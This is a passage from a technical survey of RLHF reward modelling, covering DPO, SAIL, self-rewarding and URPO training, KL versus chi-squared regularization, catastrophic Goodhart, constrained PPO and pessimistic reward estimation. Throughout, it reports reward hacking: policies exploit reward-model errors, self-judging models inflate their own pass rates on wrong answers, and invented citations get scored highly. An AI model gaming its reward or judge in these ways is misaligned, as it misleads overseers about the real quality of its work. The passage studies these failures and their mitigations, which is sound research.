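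The orders also differ in what the leader can exploit. When the reward designer leads, it can choose rewards that differ from the true ones to account for how the policy will respond. In the example with responses A and B, a reward with the correct gap of 1 produces B only 65% of the time because of the KL penalty. A designer who wants B 95% of the time must set the gap to 2.17. *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies reward design as a Stackelberg game in which the designer leads. Overstating the gap offsets the penalty when the designer is right about B, but it magnifies the harm when the designer is wrong. When the policy leads, it can pursue only the reward model's score, so anticipating how the reward model will be retrained helps only if retraining brings that score closer to the true reward. Methods that train the policy against an adversarially chosen reward do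 not assume that it will.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that in PARL, the average squared gradient of the designer's objective falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of reward updates. Li and colleagues prove a rate of 1/√K for AIHF after K updates, both for the squared gradient and for the distance between the policy and the optimal policy for the current reward. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many updates for PARL and a hundred times as many for AIHF. But the PARL proof assumes exact gradients, while the AIHF proof allows for noise from sampling demonstrations, comparisons and responses.

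Both proofs require conditions that language models do not meet. PARL's proof requires the policy to have a unique optimum and its objective to satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out flat spots anywhere except at the best value. In a large network, many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, so the optimum is not unique. The AIHF proof assumes that each policy update uses exact values for every possible next token in every context. Its bound contains a constant that grows with the square root of the number of contexts times the number of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens, so the bound guarantees nothing for a training run of realistic length.

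*Principled Penalty-Based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) uses a different approach to convergence, penalizing the leader's objective whenever the follower is not at an optimum.

Even when the conditions hold, the PARL and AIHF proofs guarantee convergence only to a stationary point, where the gradient of the nested objective is zero. That point could be a local optimum or a saddle point. It also may not be good for users, because the objective measures fit to the data. In the two-answer example for PARL, an algorithm that converged perfectly would learn a reward model that understates how much better the good answer is.

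## Using one model as both policy and reward model

Nested methods take a lot of computation because the policy and the reward model are separate networks, and every update to one changes the best parameters for the other. A single network can serve as both. Developers can either calculate a reward from the policy's probabilities, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does, or prompt the policy to grade its own answers.

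### Deriving direct preference optimization

RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the best policy, which is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). *Direct Preference Optimization* reverses the calculation. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt. Putting what remains into the usual reward-model loss gives

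L = −log σ(u), where u = β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

Here y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one. Both networks compute these probabilities directly, so developers can minimize the loss with supervised learning, without sampling from the policy or running reinforcement learning.

In the example with responses A and B, the reference probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, β was 0.5 and the optimal policy gave 0.35 and 0.65. The formula gives A an implicit reward of 0.5 × log(0.35/0.8) = −0.41 and B an implicit reward of 0.5 × log(0.65/0.2) = 0.59. These differ by 1, as the original scores did, and adding β log Z = 0.41 to both recovers the scores of 0 and 1.

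Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a strength of β · σ(−u). The factor σ(−u) is 0.73 when the implicit reward scores the rejected response one point higher, and 0.27 when it scores the chosen response one point higher. Without this weighting, the policy could degenerate. Writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref) loses no generality under mild assumptions. Rewards that differ only by a term for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy, and every such family of rewards includes one of this form.

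### What DPO removes and what it leaves

DPO uses the same network as both policy and reward model, so the policy has no separate reward model to exploit and the two cannot diverge. The policy also never searches for high-scoring responses during training. But Lambert and Calandra point out that merging the two models makes it harder to study either one alone, and the problems of choosing preference data and evaluating the result remain.

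The data are also fixed. The derivation works best when the compared responses come from the reference policy, but developers often reuse public datasets of responses from other models. The DPO paper suggests first fine-tuning the reference policy on the chosen responses, which reduces this mismatch but does not eliminate it.

Limited coverage causes a more basic problem. DPO matches RLHF exactly only if the comparisons determine the reward gap between every pair of responses, and no real dataset does this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* illustrates the problem with three possible responses and two comparisons, both between the first two responses, which win once each. If the reference policy gives all three the same probability, the loss is minimized whenever the trained policy makes the first two equally likely. A policy that never gives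 the third response therefore has the same loss as one that gives it 98% of the time. In RLHF, a reward model that scored all three equally would leave the policy at the reference, because the KL penalty penalizes any move away from it. The DPO loss contains β but does not penalize moving probability to responses outside the data.

The same paper tested this on a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step, using a single preference between two sequences. DPO and two related methods lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected sequence and moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

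### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

The same researchers looked for overoptimization in language models by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses: DPO's −log σ(u), IPO's (u − 1)² and SLiC's max(0, 1 − u). They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, at the end of one pass through the data and at four earlier points.

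Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. With a weak constraint, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model peaked after training on 25% of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference at the same settings and overoptimized almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

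IPO has an advantage over DPO because its loss is lowest at u = 1, a finite target. When every label for a pair agrees, DPO's loss keeps falling as u grows, so training pushes the rejected response toward zero probability whatever the value of β.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their best-of-N curve, a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate as the divergence grows, but don't show which formula is right.

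For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs, a usual training metric, had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Developers therefore have to generate responses and evaluate them to know when to stop training. Correcting the loss for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

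During DPO, the probability of the chosen responses often falls along with that of the rejected ones. This is expected, even if it looks alarming, when developers have first fine-tuned the reference policy on the chosen responses. The average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which must fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In the summarization runs, the win rate improved during the early part of this fall and worsened only later.

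### SAIL: the nested problem in a single level

An obvious remedy for fixed data is to train on responses from the current policy. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, start from PARL's nested problem, in which the reward must fit comparisons between responses from its own optimal policy. They then replace the reward with β log(π/π_ref), as in DPO. The inner problem disappears, because every setting of the policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, and what remains is

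maximize E[log σ(u)] over θ, with both responses sampled from π_θ.

The gradient has two terms:

E[∇ log σ(u)] + E[log σ(u) · ∇ log(π_θ(y_w|x) · π_θ(y_l|x))].

The first is DPO's update on fresh responses. The second accounts for how the policy affects which pairs it produces, and needs no inverse Hessian because the policy and the reward have the same parameters.

Ding and colleagues interpret the second term as encouraging exploration, because log σ(u) is highest when the two responses differ widely. But SAIL inherits the flaw in PARL's likelihood objective, which can favour a policy that keeps producing bad answers because they make the raters' choices easier to predict. In the experiments, the added terms have a weight of 0.2 or 0.3, which limits this effect.

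SAIL can also avoid new labels by using the policy's implicit reward to pick the winner. For a fixed pair of responses, if the policy supplied all the labels, the expected gradient on the lead u would be p(1 − p)u, where p = σ(u). A lead of one point would be pushed up with a strength of 0.20, whether or not the leading response was better, much as in R2M. In practice, SAIL mixes these labels with labels from the original dataset.

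Ding and colleagues compared three versions on UltraFeedback. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response over the dataset's chosen response. They measured the extra training time separately, on a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Added responses | Added labels | Win rate, Phi-3 (3.8B) | Win rate, Llama-3 (8B) | Extra time over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
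| Starting model | – | – | 31.3% | 34.0% | – |
| DPO | None | None | 34.2% | 39.1% | – |
| SAIL-DDP | From the dataset | Policy | 40.9% | 36.4% | 12% |
| SAIL-DPP | From the policy | Policy | 46.7% | 50.4% | 86% |
| SAIL-DPR | From the policy | Separate reward model | 42.3% | 47.2% | 189% |

Fresh responses seem to matter more than the source of the labels. SAIL-DDP, which uses no fresh responses, produced the largest gap between chosen and rejected responses on held-out data but did worse than DPO on Llama-3. This is another case where a better fit to preference pairs did not mean a better policy. SAIL-DPP became unstable when more than 30% of the training data came from the policy or when the added gradient had a weight above 0.4.

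The main baseline was DPO on fixed data. Ding and colleagues left out iterative DPO and PPO because of the compute they require, so the results do not show how much of SAIL's benefit comes from its extra gradient and how much from training on new responses.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later found a smaller advantage for SAIL over DPO in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, with win rates on UltraFeedback of 23% versus 22% using Llama-3 and 15% versus 11% using Phi-3. They also analysed SAIL's objective for a simplified policy in which only a final linear layer changes. They could guarantee that the objective curves toward a single peak only within a distance of about 0.17/β from the starting parameters.

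Their remedy is an extra penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows quickly when the policy stops producing responses that the reference policy often gives. The penalty raised the win rates to 34% and 30%. On Phi-3, however, plain SAIL had more ties and a slightly better average score from GPT-4, so whether the penalty helped there depends on the measure.

### Language models that grade their own answers

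The implicit reward is a by-product of the policy's probabilities. A language model can also act as a judge in the ordinary sense, by reading an answer and writing a grade. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the same Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, to write answers and to grade them:

1. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grades, and the researchers kept only those whose ranking of the answers agreed with people's.
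2. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The policy wrote four answers to each and graded every answer out of five, three times over.
3. They paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades and trained the policy on the pairs with DPO.
4. They repeated the second and third steps with the new policy.

Two rounds of self-grading raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The later models also did better when three of the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. But the answers had become 2.3 times as long, and these win rates were not adjusted for length. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

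The model also became better at judging responses, though mostly because of the human rankings. A version trained only on the human-written answers matched human preferences on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the grading examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-grading raised it to 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues ran the experiment in only one setting and left open whether reward hacking would appear with more rounds.

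### URPO: learning to judge and answer together

In Yuan and colleagues' method, the model gets no new training in grading after the start. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, train both skills throughout, using GRPO on batches that mix three kinds of data:

- **Reasoning problems.** A program checks the policy's answer.
- **Preference data.** The policy scores several existing responses, and its reward is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. Getting two of three pairs right earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33.
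- **Open-ended instructions.** The policy writes eight answers and then scores all eight in a single prompt. These scores are the rewards.

URPO leaves out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps so that the policy can learn to judge responses before its judgments are used as rewards. URPO uses no KL penalty.

Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and averaged 35.7 on mathematics, compared with 42.2 and 32.7 for GRPO with a separate generative reward model. URPO also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama 3.1, but the two methods were almost level on mathematics with Qwen3-8B. The Llama model had already received extra training on reasoning because reinforcement learning on the ordinary version had collapsed.

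Lu and colleagues then removed one kind of data at a time. RewardBench measures how well the model judges, and the other two columns measure how well it answers.

| Training data | RewardBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 41.6 | 24.7 |
| Reasoning and self-scored instructions | 62.4 | – | – |
| Preferences and self-scored instructions | 84.7 | 43.1 | 28.6 |
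| Preferences and reasoning | 85.2 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| All three | – | 44.8 | 35.7 |

When trained without preference data, the model was only about five points better at judging than the untrained one. Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated signals are not enough to turn a base model into a reliable judge, and that human preference data are probably essential. But their preference data included labels from language models, so the experiment shows a need for outside rankings, not specifically human ones. They also give no scores for the answers of the model trained without preferences, so the experiment tests only judging.

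Lu and colleagues also emphasize that URPO judged better than the separate reward model, scoring 85.2 against 83.6. The 85.2 comes from the training mix without self-scored instructions, so it is evidence that training on reasoning problems improves judging, but not that self-scoring does. Self-scoring did improve the model's answers, since leaving out those instructions cut its AlpacaEval 2 score by 13 points, to well below the base model's.

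### Errors shared by judge and policy

A policy can find a separate reward model's mistakes only by producing responses that trigger them. When one model serves as both policy and reward model, the two roles share some mistakes from the start. If the model treats a nonexistent paper as real, it can cite the paper in an answer and then give that answer the highest score for accuracy.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified case in which the reward is log π_t(y|x), the current policy's own log-probability for the response. If the current policy also serves as the reference for the next round, the formula for the optimal policy gives

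π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β).

Each round of training makes likely answers more likely. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 60%, the right one at 40%, and β is 1. The wrong answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. A right answer that started at 60% would rise by the same amounts. The training therefore helps when the model's most likely answer is correct and otherwise does harm.

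An outside signal can reverse the trend if it is strong enough. Let L be the log-odds of the wrong answer over the right one, and suppose the signal adds c to the reward of the right answer. With β at 1, each round changes L to 2L − c, so the right answer eventually wins only if c is greater than the value of L when the signal is introduced. Initially, L is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so a bonus of 0.5 is enough. After three rounds without the signal, L is 3.2 and the same bonus is too small. This is a reason to ground the judge early, as URPO does in its first 100 steps.

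The same failure occurs in real training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems with their own verdicts as the reward, while suppressing their step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. By the end, the judge was passing at least 74 of every 80 wrong answers.

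Adding judges from the Llama and Gemma families helped less than one might expect. They also accepted many of the wrong answers, and 55% of the wrong answers passed even when judges from all three families had to agree. The problem persisted with stronger judges, instructions to redo the calculation, and training against the combined verdict. Models from different developers can share the same weaknesses, so using a different model does not guarantee an independent judgment. However, the policy's error rate limits how far the pass rate can exceed the true accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the gap is at most five points.

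*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested how much outside information it takes to prevent such a collapse. A model solved reasoning problems and then answered yes-or-no questions about its solutions, and those answers determined the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, or even only 1%, prevented the collapse.

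The 1% result is surprising, because a trick that fools the judge on 99 of 100 prompts still earns a high average reward. The result may depend on the task or on how long the training ran. Stopping training early also avoided the collapse, but it required correct answers for a validation set and left the judge just as easy to fool.

Answer keys also provide only narrow grounding. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that a program checking only the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess with invented steps. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the outside information has to come from preference rankings, which pass the raters' biases to both the judge and the policy.

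## Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point

Joint training tries to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. Developers can instead leave the reward model unchanged and keep the policy where the scores are already reliable. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a reward model has to extrapolate as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. The simplest conservative objective therefore relies on the score near that data and penalizes the policy for moving away from it. The KL penalty does this by measuring distance from the reference policy, which serves as a proxy for the data. Other methods use a stricter measure of distance, cap the score itself, or check whether a response resembles the reward model's training data.

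### What the KL penalty misses

KL divergence averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. Suppose training raises the probability of a certain response from 0.000001 under the reference policy to 0.01. The response becomes 10,000 times as common but adds only 0.01 × ln(10,000), or about 0.09, to the KL divergence. This is about half the 0.19 produced by picking the better of two samples from the reference policy.

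With β at 0.5, the optimal policy raises the response's probability to 1% if the reward model scores it 4.6 points above the rest. A lead of 6.9 points makes it as common as all other responses combined. If the response were ten times rarer, an extra 1.15 points would make up for it. The reward model is most likely to make errors of this size on rare responses, as with the invented citations.

A larger β limits the damage from reward errors, but for a fixed reward model, the optimal policies for all values of β lie on one curve. These policies are proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and the curve runs from the reference policy toward the highest-scoring response. If the true reward rises and then falls along this curve, β only determines where on it the policy stops. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* likewise concludes from earlier experiments that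 the KL term alone does not prevent reward hacking.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the worst case for the KL penalty, in which a few responses have enormous errors. They write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a standard example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

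If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. To construct one, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score. The cost in KL is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

Suppose P(U > t) is 1/t³ and c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy produces extreme responses 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15. With a threshold of a million, it produces them once in 100,000 responses and the divergence falls to 0.0003, but the policy still gains at least 10 points. If P(U > t) were e^(−t), the divergence would be about 10 at either threshold.

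A tiny KL divergence also leaves the average of any light-tailed quantity almost unchanged, so if the true reward is light-tailed, the score can grow without limit while the true reward stays at the reference policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Raising β doesn't help, because under heavy tails Z(x) is infinite for every β and the formula for π* is undefined.

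The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them, because a policy learns from sampled responses and may never sample one that occurs once in a billion.

Light-tailed errors can lead to the opposite result. If the error X and the true reward V are independent, the weight exp(U/β) splits into exp(X/β) · exp(V/β), so the errors do not interfere with selection for true reward. True reward then rises as far as it can as β shrinks. Because real policies overoptimize, Kwa and colleagues infer that errors in practice depend on true reward. Overoptimization can occur even if errors average zero at every level of true reward. For example, if large errors occur only among middling responses, selecting for very high scores will pick those responses.

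To test whether reward models' scores are heavy-tailed or light-tailed, the researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring sequences found one so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

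Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore more a warning about possible reward functions than an explanation of the overoptimization already observed. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Bounding the reward removes the problem, but where real outcomes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, clipping also means the policy gets no extra reward for very large gains and no extra penalty for very large losses.

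### Chi-squared regularization

A penalty that uses the ratio π/π_ref itself, not its logarithm, charges much more for rare responses. The average of this ratio over the policy's responses is the coverage coefficient,

C = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

which equals the chi-squared divergence up to a constant shift and scaling. It is 1 for the reference policy. The response that went from 0.000001 to 0.01 adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to C, compared with 0.09 to the KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to a million raises C from about 100,000 to 100 million, so the manoeuvre gets more expensive where KL made it cheaper.

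*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this coefficient because it limits how much the reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. If ε is the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, the average error on another policy's responses is at most about √C · ε. In the invented-citation example, ε is 0.16 and the policy that invents citations 75% of the time has a C of about 560. The bound and the actual error are both 3.7 points.

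Subtracting β · C from the score then limits how much the policy can gain from these errors. The overestimate grows at most as √C · ε and the penalty grows as β · C, so the overestimate minus the penalty never exceeds ε²/(4β), however far the policy moves. The KL penalty grows too slowly to guarantee such a limit.

Their algorithm, χPO, changes one part of direct preference optimization (DPO). Where DPO has β · log z, with z = π/π_ref, χPO has

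β · (z + log z),

and it clips the difference between the chosen and rejected responses to a fixed range. The z comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero so that the policy can still be converted into a reward. Under this combined penalty, with β at 0.5, a score lead of 4.6 points raises the rare response from one in a million to only eight in a million. Invented citations rise from 0.1% to 0.7%, where the KL penalty alone allowed 75%.

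For any comparison policy with coverage coefficient C, the shortfall in true reward is at most on the order of

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β.

The middle term is the performance lost by being too cautious, and the last is the performance lost to overoptimization. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms about √C · ε, and ε² falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if other policies are poorly covered. DPO's guarantee, by contrast, depends on the least well covered policy it could learn.

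The proof assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy and that the model can represent the best regularized policy. The bound also includes a factor of at least e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. At R = 4 this factor is about 3,000, so the bound describes how the error scales but does not predict its size. If preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no algorithm can guarantee good results when the data are only known to cover a single good policy.

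In an example from the paper, a safe response has a reference probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0, and everything else has a reward of 0. With n comparisons, the data may well contain neither rare response, so the reward model can easily swap their rewards. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives the bad rare response 96% of the time, while χPO gives the safe one more than 99% of the time. Raising β to 0.15 makes DPO give the safe response 94% of the time, and no other β does noticeably better.

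Huang and colleagues also trained Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds for each setting. The table gives win rates against a baseline, in percent.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

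At the best setting for each method, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard error. A poor choice of β or too much training harms χPO far less than DPO, although χPO also got worse after four passes at the higher β. The comparison somewhat favours χPO, because the same β limits the policy more strongly under χPO than under DPO, and the χPO policies stayed closer to the reference.

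### Capping each reward where it stops tracking quality

Developers often add up several rewards that measure different qualities, and each may stop being useful at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this the proxy point, the value of a reward beyond which further increases coincide with lower true quality.

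The researchers trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured overlap in wording with the human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as the evaluation score. When they trained with PPO on either reward alone, this score rose and then fell. Because the two rewards are correlated, they fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all the runs and used the pair of reward values at its peak as the proxy points.

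Their most successful method, ξ-PPO, minimizes the KL divergence from the starting model subject to each reward equalling its proxy point:

minimize KL(π ‖ π_ref), with E[r_i] = θ_i for each reward i.

Each reward has a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls once the reward is above it, becoming negative if necessary. A variant, μ-PPO, only requires each reward to reach its target. It overshot the intent target and performed slightly worse. A third version maximized the rewards while keeping each below its target, but it trained less stably and performed worse than the other two.

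Both ξ-PPO and μ-PPO beat ordinary PPO over five seeds. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the researchers chose PPO's fixed weights from ten runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO also held up better than PPO when training ran three times as long.

With only one reward model, the constraint adds little in theory, because the policy with the lowest KL divergence at a given average score is again proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), with β chosen to reach that score. The method's main contribution is therefore finding a separate weight for each of several rewards. Different kinds of responses can also produce the same average score. In the invented-citation example, a policy could average one point by inventing citations a quarter of the time or by writing slightly better responses throughout.

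The basic algorithm's convergence guarantees are also limited, because they cover the average of the policies over training, not the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this for constraints that set minimum rewards. *L3Ms* (2024) replaces the learned weights with logarithmic barriers, which are penalties that grow steeply near the edge of the permitted region, and tests them on models 4.5 times as large.

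### Penalizing responses outside the training data

The reference policy is only a rough guide to where a reward model is accurate. A response can be rare under the reference policy but common in the preference data, especially if other models generated some of the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore models the preference data directly. Its reward model has a second output that learns to predict the next token of the responses in the training set. The paper calls a token unsupported if this output gives it zero probability, and a response unsupported if it contains any unsupported token. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a practical test needs a small cut-off.

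To test this, they collected responses from RLHF training runs and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with the gold reward model on 75.9% of the pairs with supported responses but only 58.1% of the pairs with unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses also grew during training.

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) applies the test through the value function, which PPO uses to estimate how much reward a partial response will eventually earn. BSPO gives any unsupported token the lowest possible value and calculates the rest as usual. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary training, however far the policy is from the reference. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the policy improves at every step until it reaches the highest reward-model score possible using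 only supported tokens. The proof therefore does not cover cases where the reward model scores a supported response incorrectly.

In the BSPO experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model relabeled 30,000 comparisons. The reward models had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and the policy was Alpaca-7B. The experiments compared BSPO with PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, constrained PPO and two methods based on ensembles of four reward models.

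BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three reward models, and its gold score kept rising as the reward-model score rose. Most of the other methods overoptimized, and unsupported tokens became much more frequent when they did. BSPO also avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty, at several values of β, had already begun to get worse. Constrained PPO held the reward-model score near its target, but the gold score kept changing.

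The test for unsupported tokens can miss an implausible response made of plausible tokens. For example, the surnames, title and year in an invented citation could each pass. BSPO also depends on the prompts in policy training resembling those in the preference data. An unfamiliar kind of prompt may have no supported response. The BSPO experiments, like others that use a gold model, provide little evidence about disagreement or shared bias among human raters.

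### The cost of a tight limit and how to choose its strength

Limiting how far the policy can move restricts good responses as well as bad ones. Suppose raters really prefer a response by four points, and the reference policy gives it 0.1% of the time. With β at 0.5, the KL penalty lets its probability rise to 75%, but χPO's penalty limits it to 0.7%. To reach 75% under χPO, developers would have to cut β to about 0.005, which would also weaken the protection against errors. BSPO avoids this trade-off only if such responses appear in the preference data.

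In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that the KL penalty penalizes some policies too little and others too much. They used PPO without a KL penalty to train a summarization policy against a deliberately pessimistic reward model. The policy moved far from the data and still performed well, so a large KL divergence does not by itself indicate overoptimization.

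Theory indicates how the limit should change with the amount of data, but it doesn't give a usable value. For χPO, the best β shrinks as the data grow, but it also depends on an unknown quantity, the coverage of the policy that developers hope to match. Huang and colleagues' fallback is to set β proportional to 1/√n, which works for every comparison policy at once. The resulting bound grows with C instead of √C, so it is ten times as large when C is 100. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, but they still have to choose the target.

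In the experiments of Moskovitz and colleagues, the thresholds had to be set fairly precisely. With thresholds 10% below the proxy points, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. With thresholds 10% above them, the policy kept increasing the rewards past the point where this was useful, and also did worse. Thresholds set without accounting for the correlation between the two rewards were less effective than thresholds set jointly.

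Finding those thresholds took ten runs and repeated access to the evaluation score. The researchers also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run with Nelder-Mead, an optimization method that needs no gradients. That run lasted 256,000 steps, twice the usual length. This method performed well with far less total computation, though one search settled on a local peak instead of the best thresholds. The starting guesses also had a fair chance of including a good pair, because there were only two rewards and the range of achievable values was narrow.

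## Optimizing against the worst plausible reward function

Developers can start from the reward functions that are consistent with the preference data, instead of measuring how far the policy has moved. This approach uses a principle called pessimism from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. Researchers keep every explanation that fits the data well and judge each policy by the one under which it does worst. In RLHF, the explanations are reward functions.

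### A small example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a plain answer, a detailed answer and a rare answer. Raters preferred the detailed answer to the plain one in 73 of 100 comparisons, and the rare answer to the plain one in four of five. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of these preferences estimate the differences in reward between the answers.

| Response | Comparisons with the plain answer | Best estimate of its lead | Approximate 95% range |
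|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 100 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Rare | 5 | 1.4 | −0.8 to 3.6 |

A policy that maximizes the best estimate always gives the rare answer. Under the worst plausible reward function, the rare answer scores 0.8 points below the plain one and the detailed answer scores 0.6 above it, so a pessimistic policy that must pick one response picks the detailed answer. This choice does not depend on distance from the reference policy. If raters had compared the rare answer 100 times and preferred it 80 times, the lower limit of its lead over the plain answer would be 0.9, and the pessimistic policy would choose it.

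The example measures every response against the plain answer because comparisons identify only differences in reward. Without a baseline, every policy's worst-case reward would be arbitrarily low, and pessimism could not rank policies. Measuring each policy's lead over a baseline solves this problem, but the data must cover the baseline well. If the rare answer were the baseline, its lead over itself would be zero, while the detailed answer's lead over it could be as low as −2.6, so pessimism would choose the rare answer.

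### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what this principle guarantees for a simple reward model, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features, such as the last hidden layer of a pretrained language model, and θ is a list of weights. Their algorithm has four steps:

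1. Fit the weights to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, as usual. Call the result θ̂.
2. Compute Σ, the average of Δφ Δφᵀ over the dataset, where Δφ is the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. Σ records which directions in feature space the comparisons have tested.
3. Keep every θ within a distance f of θ̂. The distance uses Σ, so the weights can vary more in directions that the data hardly test.
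4. Choose the policy with the highest value of (φ_π − v) · θ̂ − f · ‖φ_π − v‖.

In the last step, φ_π is the policy's average feature vector, v is the baseline's, and ‖z‖ is √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z). Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix keeps Σ invertible. The first term is the best estimate of the policy's lead over the baseline, and the second is the most that any θ in the set could lower that estimate. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

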